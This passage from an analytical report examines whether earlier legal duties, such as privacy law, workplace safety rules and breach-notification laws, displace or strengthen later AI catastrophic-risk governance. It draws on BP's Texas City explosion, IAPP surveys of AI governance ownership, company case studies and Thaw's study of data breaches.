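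### When paperwork counts as compliance

A different worry about early legal duties comes from sociology. Lauren Edelman asked why American workplaces remained so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Her explanation, as Waldman (2020) describes it in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, was that the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up deciding what it means. She called this legal endogeneity.

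Congress banned discrimination at work without defining it, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to decide what the law required. Because their job was to protect the employer, they treated the law mainly as a lawsuit risk. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up grievance procedures and appointed diversity officers, and their counterparts at other firms copied them. Employees with complaints went to one of these offices before going to a lawyer. When cases reached court, judges at first mentioned that the employer had such procedures, later treated them as evidence of fairness, and eventually sometimes accepted their mere existence as sufficient.

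The Supreme Court gave companies that wanted to avoid liability a strong reason to invest in grievance procedures, whether or not those procedures reduced harassment. In 1986 it ruled that having a grievance procedure did not by itself defeat a harassment claim, but suggested that a better procedure might protect the employer. In 1998 it made this a formal defence for employers who had taken reasonable care, if the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer.

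*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on things about the organisation that they could not observe. A follow-up study, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Court opinions can't show how often these employers had discriminated, so some of the structures may have deserved the judges' trust.

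Waldman thinks privacy law is also drifting towards symbolic compliance. He draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and software vendors, along with product demonstrations and trade literature. Much of the law is vague enough for companies to interpret, and where it is specific it often requires a process. Vendors sell software that produces the records of that process. Waldman accepts that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, and thinks the drift is still reversible. He told TeachPrivacy, a privacy training company's blog, that he didn't blame bad people for the problem. In his view, even well-meaning staff work inside companies that redirect their efforts to serve the company.

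Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* comes closer to claiming path dependence. It argues that staff who complete impact assessments year after year come to believe that privacy law consists of completing documents, and stop considering other ways of protecting people. If so, a privacy team asked to take on catastrophic risk may not think of experimenting on the model.

Some in the field dispute the diagnosis. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes the privacy lawyer Al Gidari, who called it "a false conclusion" that assessments aren't working. Waldman's interviews describe how companies comply, but they can't show how much worse off consumers would be if nobody filled in the forms. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan earlier interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, and such officers can do much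 that the statute doesn't spell out. Even *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a sympathetic review of Edelman's book, treats the question of when symbolic structures might be effective as open.

Symbolic compliance also fits poorly with the multitask argument. In the multitask model, a privacy law is harmful because the firm puts real effort into obeying it. In Waldman's account, the firm complies mainly on paper, which costs little and should leave plenty of money for a biology team. A firm could have both problems, since paperwork can take many hours without protecting anyone. But a low privacy budget would be evidence against crowding out, while being consistent with symbolic compliance.

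Symbolic compliance could carry over from one law to the next, since a firm that has satisfied one regulator with documents will probably try documents on another. The new frontier AI laws look vulnerable to this because developers largely write their own frameworks. A judge can easily see whether a framework exists but can hardly tell whether the model behind it is safe, and Edelman and her colleagues found that judges deferred most in this kind of situation. However, the same could happen at a laboratory that had never run a privacy office, because symbolic compliance in Edelman's account starts with a vague law and doesn't depend on an earlier one.

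### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of an old vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the explosion and urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. BP appointed the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel's report (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that mostly hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires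 and explosions that can kill many people at once.

Before the explosion, BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety at its five US refineries. Those rates had improved a good deal, which according to the Baker Panel gave BP false confidence that process safety was acceptable too. BP did track some process safety figures, but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated. Many of its staff worked on process safety, but the refining business had no high-ranking leader for it. Head office had also launched so many initiatives that the panel wrote of "initiative overload". Safety audits focused more on whether legally required management systems were in place than on whether they worked.

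The panel was instructed not to look for the causes of the explosion, so its report can't establish that the reliance on injury rates led to the deaths. The CSB did look for causes, and found in its final report of March 2007 that BP's managers "paid attention to, measured, and rewarded" personal safety. The refinery's injury rate was about a third of the industry average, although three people had died there in 2004, and managers raised the site's bonuses after those deaths. Staff knew that something was wrong, and the refinery's business plan for 2005 included a warning that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

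The CSB also described a habit of ticking boxes, similar to what Edelman describes. Staff had marked the hazard review for a group of temporary trailers as complete without significant analysis. All 15 people who died were in or near those trailers.

This seems to closely resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher, with injuries in place of test scores. But BP had also set out to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, when much of the equipment was in disrepair. Budget cuts reduce the effort that goes into everything, so process safety would have suffered even if BP had measured both kinds of safety equally well. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety work to cut costs.

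A process safety rule was already in force at the time of the explosion, which complicates using Texas City as a warning about early legal duties. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had introduced the rule in May 1992, nearly 13 years earlier. It required companies to analyse hazards, maintain equipment and keep accurate safety information, and it covered the unit that exploded. BP therefore had a legal duty to control this kind of danger and did not meet it. The required hazard analyses had repeatedly missed the possibility that the tower might overfill and release liquid.

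OSHA had done little to enforce the duty. Before the explosion, it had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. Over the 20 years before the explosion, it collected $77,860 in penalties from the site, or less than $4,000 a year. Afterwards, it found 301 violations of the most serious type and fined BP $21 million. In the model's terms, the law had barely changed the weight on process safety before the explosion.

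Part of the reason was that OSHA also relied on injury rates. The CSB found that the agency's focus on workplaces with high rates had reduced its attention to rare catastrophes. A refinery with a third of the average injury rate would not have stood out. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA had promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing sites to inspect. If early work on injuries crowded out later work on explosions, it seems to have done so at the regulator as well as at the company.

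It is hard to say how much of this was due to the order of the duties. OSHA had policed ordinary workplace injuries for about two decades before it had a process safety rule, which fits the idea that the older duty continued to shape how firms managed safety. But injuries would be easier to count than major explosions even if both duties had begun on the same day, because a large refinery has some injuries every year and may go decades without a major explosion. Other companies used injury rates in the same way, as the Baker Panel acknowledged, and most of their refineries had no major explosion. An investigation that starts from a disaster can't show how often an early duty leads to one, though it can show how displacement might happen.

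The industry has since tried to fix the measurement problem. The CSB lists standards for process safety indicators among the improvements that followed its recommendations. By the disaster's twentieth anniversary in 2025, recipients had closed all but one of the 26 recommendations, according to ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary*. The remaining one is for OSHA to revise its process safety rule to cover more kinds of change at a plant. An AI developer could likewise count, for example, the dangerous-capability tests it finished before a launch. That would help catastrophic risk compete for attention, though staff might then try to improve the count rather than reduce the risk.

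### The case for building on early duties

The opposing view takes its main concept from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), although they were writing about research and innovation. A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, a company with no chemists is unlikely to notice that a new result in chemistry matters to it.

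On this view, complying with an early duty gives a firm knowledge it can use for later safety duties. A firm that has obeyed the GDPR for some years should know what data it holds and which team runs each system. It has people who can write up a risk for executives, and a budget line that nobody has to justify from scratch. Some deadlines also match. The GDPR generally gives a firm 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, and the RAISE Act allows the same time for a safety incident. A firm with an on-call team for breaches could have that team handle safety incidents too, once it had been trained to recognise them.

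How much earlier knowledge helps depends on how closely it is related to the new duty. Knowing who has access to a customer database helps a firm protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, but it doesn't help the firm judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that invests too little in a field early on may be unable to build expertise in it later. A firm that spent its first decade hiring privacy lawyers might therefore struggle to tell a good biologist from a bad one. So the concept supports the idea that early privacy work helps with some later duties, and it gives another reason to think that the choice of first framework matters.

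The worked example can include this kind of help. Suppose the privacy law has doubled the weight on privacy and total effort is still 10, but experience with privacy makes each unit of catastrophic-risk work 50% more effective. The weight on catastrophic risk rises from 1 to 1.5, and the split becomes 6.4 units for privacy and 3.6 for catastrophic risk. The catastrophic-risk team has less effort than the 5 units it had before the law but achieves more, since 1.5 × √3.6 is about 2.85 and √5 is about 2.24. Experience would have to make the work about 30% more effective to make up for the lost effort, which seems plausible for incident reporting but far-fetched for virology.

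BP is a discouraging example. The Baker Panel judged its personal safety system relatively effective, so the company knew how to set a safety goal and get thousands of workers to take it seriously. Yet very little of that ability seems to have carried over to process safety, a closely related subject, in the same refineries.

Management-based rules are probably the most useful early duties because they leave a firm with a reusable routine for finding risks. Coglianese and Lazer argue that firms usually know more about their own operations than a regulator does, so a rule that makes firms plan can put to use knowledge that a fixed requirement would waste. But OSHA's process safety rule was largely of this kind, and the hazard analyses at Texas City still missed the risk of overfilling the tower, so the value of a routine depends on how well people use it and inspectors check it.

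Many practitioners nevertheless advise firms to build on their existing processes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations handle AI risks together with other critical risks, such as those to privacy and security, partly because this is more efficient. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems combine its risk process with one they must already run under another EU law. Compliance advisers often tell clients to begin with the inventory, assessment form and committee they already have. This advice is probably sound for a hospital group buying a model to summarise patient notes, since many of the risks involve patient data and unreliable software. It is weaker for a developer testing a model for weapons knowledge. In both cases the advice concerns cost and convenience, and little measurement supports it.

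### What would tell the views apart

A researcher could start with each firm's total safety budget. If the total stays flat after a privacy law takes effect and spending on catastrophic risk falls, the privacy work has crowded out the catastrophic-risk work. If the total rises by at least the cost of the new privacy work, the firm does not need to cut other safety spending. Because AI developers grow so fast, the researcher would also need to compare these firms with similar ones that the law did not cover, or covered later. To show that order mattered, the researcher would also need to study some firms that built their catastrophic-risk teams first.

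Staff hours can show displacement that a budget doesn't. The accounts still list a biologist under catastrophic risk even if she spends two days a week filling out forms for the privacy office. But fewer hours don't necessarily mean less safety work, since an experienced team may get more done in less time, as the 3.6 units did. It would help to record the work as well as the hours, including how many tests the team finished before a launch and how long a worrying result waited before someone with authority looked at it.

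It also matters whether the later risk has its own owner, meaning a senior person with no competing duty who controls a budget and can go to the board. BP had many people working on process safety but nobody senior in refining whose job it was. An AI developer with an impressive organisation chart could have the same gap, for instance if its head of catastrophic risk also answers for privacy fines.

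A budget cut would test this. In the model, a firm that puts 8 units of effort into privacy and 2 into catastrophic risk, then loses a tenth of its total effort, shrinks both teams by the same proportion, to 7.2 and 1.8. But if privacy law sets a minimum of 8, the catastrophic-risk team absorbs the whole cut and falls from 2 to 1. An owner with real authority might be able to prevent that, or at least make the board decide it openly.

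## What privacy programmes passed on to AI governance

Many companies ran a privacy office for years before anyone there worked on AI governance, the rules and reviews by which a firm decides how to build or use AI. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied privacy offices before those offices did much work on AI. *Privacy in Europe* (2013) compared the American privacy chiefs they had interviewed earlier with counterparts in Germany, France and Spain. Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the United Kingdom.

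### Privacy offices in five countries

Bamberger and Mulligan asked regulators, lawyers, academics and journalists to name the leaders in the field, then interviewed those leaders for about two hours each. They also read organisation charts and talked to engineers at the leaders' firms. The 2013 article draws on more than 60 interviews held between 2008 and 2012, and the book on more than 100. Most interviewees worked for large companies with a good reputation for privacy, so the results don't describe ordinary firms.

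In the United States and Germany, the privacy chief usually ranked near the top of the company, and trained staff in the business units raised privacy questions while engineers were still designing a product. In Spain the expertise mostly stayed with a central legal team, while French firms varied a good deal. Privacy staff in Spain and France concentrated on the filings their regulator required. The two researchers told the law professor Daniel Solove in an interview about the book that British privacy leads came from lower levels of management.

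Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of this to how each country's law worked. The FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices left American firms to work out what privacy required. German law was more detailed but still needed interpretation, and it required firms above a certain size to appoint an independent data protection officer. French law relied on licensing and registration, and the Spanish regulator publicly fined firms over formal requirements. Interpreting a vague duty takes more in-house expertise than registering databases, which mainly requires someone to fill in the forms.

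In the interviews, German officers were confident that they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often thought full compliance was impossible. One French officer who had worked with all four systems suggested that this was because the Germans understood compliance as running a good programme, and the others as meeting every formal requirement.

The dates suggest that starting early did not have a strong effect. Germany passed its federal privacy law in 1977 and France followed in 1978, yet their leading firms developed quite different privacy offices. The FTC became active on privacy only in the 1990s, but leading American firms developed offices much like the German ones. The kind of law fits this pattern better than its age does. Pressure on firms also fits the pattern, because it came from works councils in Germany and privacy advocates in the United States but was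 slight in France. The comparison covers the age of a single duty, so it can't show what happens when a firm takes on two duties in a different order.

German privacy offices had also changed. In 1999, more than twenty years after the law was passed, data protection there was still rather bureaucratic. German officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that they had since used their legal independence to build a role modelled on that of their American counterparts, which they knew about through professional associations. DiMaggio and Powell describe this kind of copying, and it changed two decades of established practice, at least at the leading firms.

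Privacy was once a new duty too, and privacy programmes seem to have worked best when firms added them to something older. The French firms that put the most resources into privacy had attached it to an existing ethics programme, compliance structure or security system. American firms had made privacy part of their general risk management, which gave the privacy chief access to auditors and executives.

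The GDPR has applied the same privacy law across the EU since 2018. It requires many firms to appoint a data protection officer and removed the general duty to register databases with a regulator, so it should have moved French and Spanish firms towards the German arrangement. The interviews ended too early to test this. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (2024), a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, allows a rough transatlantic comparison. In 2023, organisations with headquarters in Europe completed an average of 357 data protection impact assessments, compared with 81 for North American ones. The North American organisations handled more requests from individuals, averaging 3,519 compared with 2,138. Privacy work therefore still differed between the two regions after five years of the GDPR, though a few very large firms can heavily skew such averages.

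### Who runs AI governance

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) gives the best breakdown of which department has primary responsibility for AI governance and which executive the most senior person in that work ultimately reports to. It draws on a survey that the IAPP ran in spring 2024, with more than 670 respondents in 45 countries.

| Department in charge | Share of organisations | Reports to head of legal | Reports to chief information officer |
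|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 34% | 6% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 56% | 3% |
| IT | 17% | 2% | 43% |
| Data governance | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 26% | 10% |
| Security | 5% | 4% | 8% |

When an organisation gives AI governance to its privacy office, the work usually comes under executives who already oversaw privacy, as we would expect if existing lines of authority persist. The IAPP suspects that the executive also influences the choice of office, by placing AI governance in one he or she already controls.

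Responsibility for AI governance can still shift between departments. At the staffing company Randstad, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of AI in 2018 and brought in the IT department. After the chief technology officer left, the programme gradually moved away from IT and towards privacy and compliance. That departure may have mattered more than which department had the older duty.

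The low figure for security also counts against the idea that the framework a firm adopted first ends up governing AI. Many American companies had security duties before they had a privacy office, but security ran AI governance in only 24 of the organisations surveyed. However, the IAPP is the privacy profession's own body and sells training and certificates in AI governance. It recruits respondents from its own community, so its survey probably underrepresents firms where security is in charge. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* (2026) that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias".

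Far more privacy staff work on AI governance than lead it. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 69% of chief privacy officers had taken on some responsibility for AI governance, and 55% of privacy professionals worked in a team that had. *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* (Troester-Falk, 2026) puts the figure for privacy professionals at 68%, citing the IAPP's latest salary report. These figures are compatible with privacy being in charge at only 22% of organisations, because a firm can ask its privacy lawyers to review an AI product and leave the decision to someone else.

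Privacy staff have a financial reason to take on AI governance. Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in March and April 2025 for the *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. The median salary was about $123,000 for people who worked only on privacy and $169,700 for those who worked on both privacy and AI governance. Senior people are more likely to do both, which probably explains some of the gap, but a privacy officer who sees those figures will still be inclined to argue that AI belongs in the privacy office.

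Organisations still had no standard arrangement in 2026. Casovan described some that had added AI to the duties of their privacy staff, and others where a privacy employee had come to work almost entirely on AI and someone else had taken over privacy. The second arrangement started as an extension and has become closer to a parallel system. A survey of only which department is in charge would miss that change if both people still belonged to the privacy office.

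### From a privacy form to an AI form

AI governance inherited assessment forms as well as staff from privacy offices. LaLonde and Kanthasamy's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* gives IAPP figures from 2023 showing that more than half of those designing an approach to AI governance were building it on a privacy programme, and more than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. A common method is to add questions about AI to the privacy form.

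That form was itself adapted from the impact assessments that governments in the United States and Britain had used to check whether regulations achieved their aims at a reasonable cost. New Zealand applied the idea to privacy, and regulators in Australia and Canada also adopted it early, as Bamberger and Mulligan recount. The United States required privacy assessments of federal agencies in 2002, and Britain published a handbook in December 2007.

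The GDPR's data protection impact assessment has four main fields: description, necessity, risks and measures. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a similar document, called a fundamental rights impact assessment, from public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI systems, such as banks that score borrowers. Where a privacy assessment already covers a point, the new document only has to supplement it, so the legislators expected organisations to extend their privacy assessments.

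The third column of this table combines the AI Act's requirements with questions a firm might reasonably add for itself.

| Field | What the privacy form covers | What an AI version adds | What still has no place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Which personal data the firm will use, and why | Which system it will use, for how long and how often | What else the model could do in other hands |
| Necessity | Whether the purpose justifies using the data | Whether a simpler tool would do | Whether anyone should build or release the model |
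| Risks | Harm from misuse or loss of people's data | Harm to groups affected by the system's decisions | Harm to strangers through what the model enables |
| Measures | Access limits, encryption, deletion | Human oversight, complaints, a plan for failures | A level of capability at which development stops |

Suppose a staffing company wants a model to rank job applicants. Under "description", the privacy form already covers the CVs and old hiring records, and the AI version adds the model's supplier and the number of recruiters who will rely on the ranking. Under "necessity", the privacy reviewer asks whether the ranking needs applicants' dates of birth, and an AI reviewer also asks whether a keyword search would work as well. Under "risks", the privacy form would list a leak of CVs, and a reviewer could easily add that the model might rank women lower. The extended form suits this case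 well because the people at risk are the ones whose data the company holds.

The "measures" field is harder to adapt. A privacy team knows how to delete an applicant's CV from a database, but Troester-Falk points out that deletion may mean something different once a company has trained a model on the CV. Removing the CV's influence may require retraining the model or using specialised techniques that many suppliers haven't adopted at scale. A supplier might sign the usual deletion clause and still be unable to fulfil it. The form needs a question about what deletion means for this system and how the supplier can demonstrate it.

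Suppose a developer trains a model on published virology papers. The personal data in them is mostly authors' names and e-mail addresses. A reviewer using the privacy form would ask how long the developer needs to keep the addresses, and might reasonably rate the project low risk. The form would not prompt the reviewer to ask whether the model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Similarly, a privacy office that screens projects for personal data might never review a model that controls pumps at a waterworks using only sensor readings, even though that model could poison a town.

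The GDPR covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which surely include staying alive, but only risks that come from handling personal data. An attacker who uses a model's advice to grow a pathogen harms people whose data may never have been used to train or run the model.

A privacy office could quickly add the missing question "Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" but a privacy analyst has no way to answer it. Answering it requires experiments on the model, people who can judge the results, and a decision in advance about which result would stop the project. Without these, an analyst will probably write "no" or "not applicable".

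Timing is a further difficulty. A firm normally does a privacy assessment before it starts using the data, and again when the risk changes. But a model may acquire a dangerous ability halfway through training, when nobody has planned a review.

The scoring system used for privacy risks can also work badly for AI risks. Many firms rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two. A misdirected e-mail that happens every week and annoys one customer scores 5 (5 × 1). A one-in-10,000 chance that a product helps to kill a million people also scores 5 (1 × 5), although the expected number of deaths is 100. The scale can work tolerably when the worst outcome is a large data breach, because severities then vary less.

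### How companies extended their privacy programmes

IBM is the clearest case in the IAPP's 2025 report. Its managers gave the Chief Privacy Office the job of ensuring that the company developed and used AI responsibly, and eventually renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The office already had a system for tracking privacy impact assessments and managing GDPR compliance, which it expanded to cover AI. Technical specialists adapted the software, and lawyers worked out what the AI assessments should require. Compliance specialists in the business units help manage the assessments.

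IBM extended its existing tools and staff but put some of the authority in a new body, an AI Ethics Board that governs AI ethics policies and practices. In the company's account, reusing the privacy tools made the transition smooth and let it maintain the pace of AI development. These are real benefits to IBM, but they are matters of convenience, and the case study includes no measure of whether the reviews caught more problems. The risks it lists as prompting the work include bias and a lack of transparency, both of which an extended privacy system can handle fairly well.

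Mastercard's programme also grew out of privacy work. Its privacy and data strategy teams worked closely together on the GDPR for almost five years, and in 2022 the company brought them together in a central AI governance programme. The chief privacy officer now co-chairs the council that reviews potentially high-risk projects. The core team concentrates on higher-risk cases that use personal information or may affect people, society or the company's reputation. The personal information criterion comes from privacy work, while the others are broad enough to cover almost any harm.

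TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, is a partial counterexample to Waldman's worry that people who fill in assessments for years stop thinking of other methods. Its Data & Trust Office worked on privacy and data ethics before generative AI arrived. Now any employee can join the company's "Purple Team", which attacks its AI tools to find weaknesses before release. A privacy culture evidently doesn't prevent experiments, but TELUS tests for functionality and fragility, which is very different from testing a model's knowledge of pathogens.

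Boston Consulting Group came closer to replacement. It looked at the software on sale, found nothing that met its needs, and built one tool for all its digital risks. Specialists in security, data protection, law and engineering all enter their findings in it. Most firms with a few dozen AI projects couldn't justify the expense, but Boston Consulting Group reviews enough client projects to do so.

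At Cohere, a start-up that builds its own models, by contrast, a Responsible Machine Learning team leads the work, with experts in safety modelling and AI security alongside lawyers and policy staff. The team works on the models themselves, including how well they resist security threats, misinformation and bias. According to the IAPP, Cohere was planning to publish a safety framework in line with the Seoul commitments.

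Mastercard processes payments and Cohere trains models, so they would probably have needed different teams even if their histories had been the same. Cohere's lack of an old privacy programme to extend therefore may not explain why it built a technical team. IBM is a better comparison because it also develops AI, and its privacy office did take on AI governance, but it is much older and larger than Cohere. The companies wrote or supplied these accounts for a report about good practice, so none of them describes a programme that failed.

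Extending privacy assessments to cover AI is tempting because it would take much less staff time than a separate team. The average organisation in the IAPP's 2024 report completed 393 privacy impact assessments and 153 data protection impact assessments in a year. Spending an extra hour on AI questions in each would take 546 hours, or about a third of one employee's working year. A separate team of even three specialists would use roughly ten times as many hours.

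### Does privacy leadership work better?

The IAPP concluded from its 2024 survey that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams were probably the better choices to lead AI governance. It based this mainly on how confident respondents were that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52% were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 74% where ethics and compliance led AI governance, 67% where privacy led, and 36% where IT led.

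Some of this difference probably comes from whether respondents thought the Act applied to their organisation. The IAPP's total includes the 23% who said it didn't. Excluding them raises the overall share who were confident from 52% to 68%. It would also raise the privacy-led group's 67%, so a gap could remain. But IT led AI governance at 28% of organisations that didn't use AI, compared with 17% of all organisations. Among respondents at organisations that didn't use AI, only 19% were confident and 46% said the Act didn't apply. A low score for IT may therefore partly reflect its tendency to run AI governance at organisations that use little AI.

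Company size could also explain part of the result. Organisations where ethics and compliance led averaged 43,460 employees, against 24,565 for the whole sample, and larger organisations were generally more confident. The groups are also small. If security's 5% is 24 organisations, the 6% where ethics and compliance led is about 30.

The respondents were also predicting how they would cope with the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, a few months after the survey, and whose duties start in stages. Many worked in privacy and were in effect assessing their own department. They seem to have been somewhat optimistic, since 66% of organisations with privacy in charge spent less than $100,000 a year on AI governance. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them were confident of complying on a budget that would hardly pay for one specialist.

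Even well-founded confidence about the AI Act would be little evidence of how well an organisation manages catastrophic risk. For most of these organisations, the relevant duties concerned uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. An employer can meet all of them without testing a model for dangerous knowledge. The Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but the survey's respondents mostly described using AI for tasks like data analysis and customer service.

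BP's managers wrongly took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was under control. A privacy team could make a similar mistake by taking a full set of AI assessments as a sign that its company had a powerful model's risks under control. To test whether privacy leadership helps, a researcher could plant the same faults in comparable AI projects at privacy-led and IT-led firms and count how many each review caught. Some of the faults would have to involve no personal data, or the privacy teams would have an unfair advantage.

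### Work that nobody else owns

Troester-Falk, who founded the privacy company BlueSky PrivacyStack, writes for privacy officers who have just received AI governance as one large assignment. She advises them to sort it into work to keep, learn, redirect or buy. They should keep what they already do well, such as checking whether a new use of data fits the purpose the company collected it for. She says they need to learn enough about AI to ask useful questions about topics such as deletion, but don't have to become machine learning engineers.

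She advises redirecting work because she distinguishes between setting a requirement and carrying it out. A privacy officer can require the company to test a high-risk system for bias before using it, but the data science team should choose the measures and run the tests. Security staff should handle attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions or that corrupt its training data. The company will have to buy some things, such as software that monitors a model's behaviour or an independent audit.

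The team that should do the technical work may be overloaded or may not exist. The privacy office then tends to take on that work because executives are already looking to it for an answer. Troester-Falk warns that this may solve the immediate problem but "can dilute the privacy function over time". She recommends writing each handover into the company's governance documents, because verbal agreements rarely survive a reorganisation.

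The later duty draws effort away from the earlier one, since the same few people now have to do both. Critics of early legal duties fear the reverse. Privacy offices also have less spare capacity than they did. For its State of Privacy 2026 report, ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 people who work in privacy. The median privacy team had five members, down from eight a year earlier, and 47% of respondents said they had too few technical privacy staff. Half expected a budget cut in the next 12 months. Different people answer each year, so the real fall in team size may be smaller, and the survey doesn't show that AI work caused it.

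An office that has lost three of its eight members is poorly placed to learn a new technical field. The AI tests are likely to suffer if it keeps up with its legal deadlines, and the privacy work falls behind if it gives priority to AI.

Troester-Falk bases her scheme on experience and judgement and gives no data on firms that tried it. It is still a sensible way to avoid the worst of the extension problem, since it makes someone ask who is competent to do each task. But privacy officers can only redirect work they recognise as necessary. Troester-Falk's examples of technical work include bias tests, attacks on models and records of how a model was built. They do not include testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which most of her readers have no reason to do because their companies only use AI. At a company that trains frontier models, someone outside the privacy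 office would have to add that test.

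## What breach and security laws did to security teams

The order in which firms adopt obligations can be studied more closely in security law than in privacy law, because American banks and hospitals generally started with security plans, while most other organisations started with breach notices. In a 2014 study, Thaw compared how well the two groups prevented data losses and also interviewed nine chief information security officers.

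### Two groups and their breaches

Thaw took his figures from DataLossDB, a database of publicly known data losses that volunteers helped to compile. It listed 2,107 breaches at American organisations from 2000 to 2010 that fit his study. Of these, 810 were in sectors that already had federal security rules (354 in finance and 456 in health care), and the other 1,297 were in sectors that had none.

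In both groups, few organisations had any reason to disclose a loss until about the summer of 2004. Reports then rose as state laws took effect and firms learned about them, and fell from about the summer of 2008. Thaw assumed that by then every organisation knew and obeyed its duty to report, and that fewer reports therefore meant fewer breaches. He fitted a straight line to each group's monthly reports from then to the end of 2010.

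| | Finance and health care | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Reported breaches, 2000 to 2010 | 810 | 1,297 |
| Change in monthly reports, per month, after mid-2008 | −0.15 | −0.59 |
| p-value of that change | 0.12 | 0.00002 |
| Monthly reports on the fitted line, second half of 2008 | 14 | 27 |
| Monthly reports on the fitted line, December 2010 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows follow from his slopes and intercepts if he numbered the months from January 2000, as his totals imply.

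Breaches fell faster in the sectors without earlier rules, which Thaw took as evidence that the earlier rules had worked. He assumed that both groups had equal incentives and resources, and that nobody can prevent every breach. The group that improved more slowly must then have had less left to improve, because the earlier rules had already made it do much of the work. The slopes differ by a factor of 3.9, so he inferred that the two kinds of rule together may be "as much as four times more effective" than breach laws alone, at least in the short term.

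### Testing the fourfold advantage

The slope for finance and health care is too uncertain to support the ratio of four, because the true slope might be zero. The estimate's p-value of 0.12 means that if reports had no real trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this far from zero about one time in eight. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.34 reports per month to a rise of 0.04. Thaw attributes this uncertainty to a few unusual months near the start of the period. The gap between the two groups is better supported, because it remained when he varied the starting dates, although its size changed.

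He also concluded that breach laws improved security at banks and hospitals, because their reports fell after 2008. His only evidence is that decline, which chance could explain.

A shallow slope can also mean slow progress. Suppose retailers begin with ten preventable breaches a month and eliminate five within a year. Banks that had already eliminated eight of their ten might eliminate one of the remaining two. Banks that had eliminated none, and were slow to start, might also eliminate one. Both groups of banks would show the same shallow slope, though only the first was well prepared.

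To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many breaches each group had for its size. Both groups had about ten reports a month by the end of 2010, according to the fitted lines, but nobody knows how many organisations were in each group. A larger group starts with more breaches, so its count falls more steeply even if each member improves no faster. Reports fell by about 63% in the other sectors and 30% in finance and health care, so the proportional gap is closer to twofold than fourfold.

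Even if Thaw is right that the slope reflects preparation, a group with a quarter as much room to improve is not necessarily four times as effective. If banks had been stopping 90% of preventable breaches and other sectors 60%, banks would have had a quarter as large a share left to stop, but they would have been only 1.5 times as effective.

The two groups differed in more than their laws. Banks lose money directly when thieves get in, so they had good reason to invest in security before GLBA. Thaw recognises that finance and health care may have had stronger incentives because they handle more sensitive data. Congress also began requiring health organisations to report breaches in 2009, in the middle of the period he measured. A new reporting duty tends to produce more reports, which would have flattened the slope for that group however well prepared it was.

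Page's test of whether order matters requires the same two events in opposite sequences. The main problem with applying it here is that the first group had a planning rule and then breach laws, while most firms in the second group had only breach laws. The FTC did push some firms in the second group towards written security programmes, but Thaw left its orders out because few firms paid attention to them until late in the decade. His result is therefore better evidence about the effect of having two kinds of rule than about which came first. Even the first group's sequence is uncertain for many hospitals, given their deadline of April 2005, and health care supplied more than half of that group's breaches.

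A cleaner comparison would use retailers that came under FTC orders after years under breach laws. Those orders were generally modeled on the security rule for finance, so these retailers would have had much the same two duties as banks, but in the opposite order. However, the FTC mostly picks firms whose security has failed badly, so a researcher would have to compare them with banks that had equally poor records.

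### How the encryption exemption worked

New York's breach notification law, for example, applies when someone without authorisation obtains a person's name or other identifier together with a social security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number and its access code. It exempts encrypted data unless the thief also has the key.

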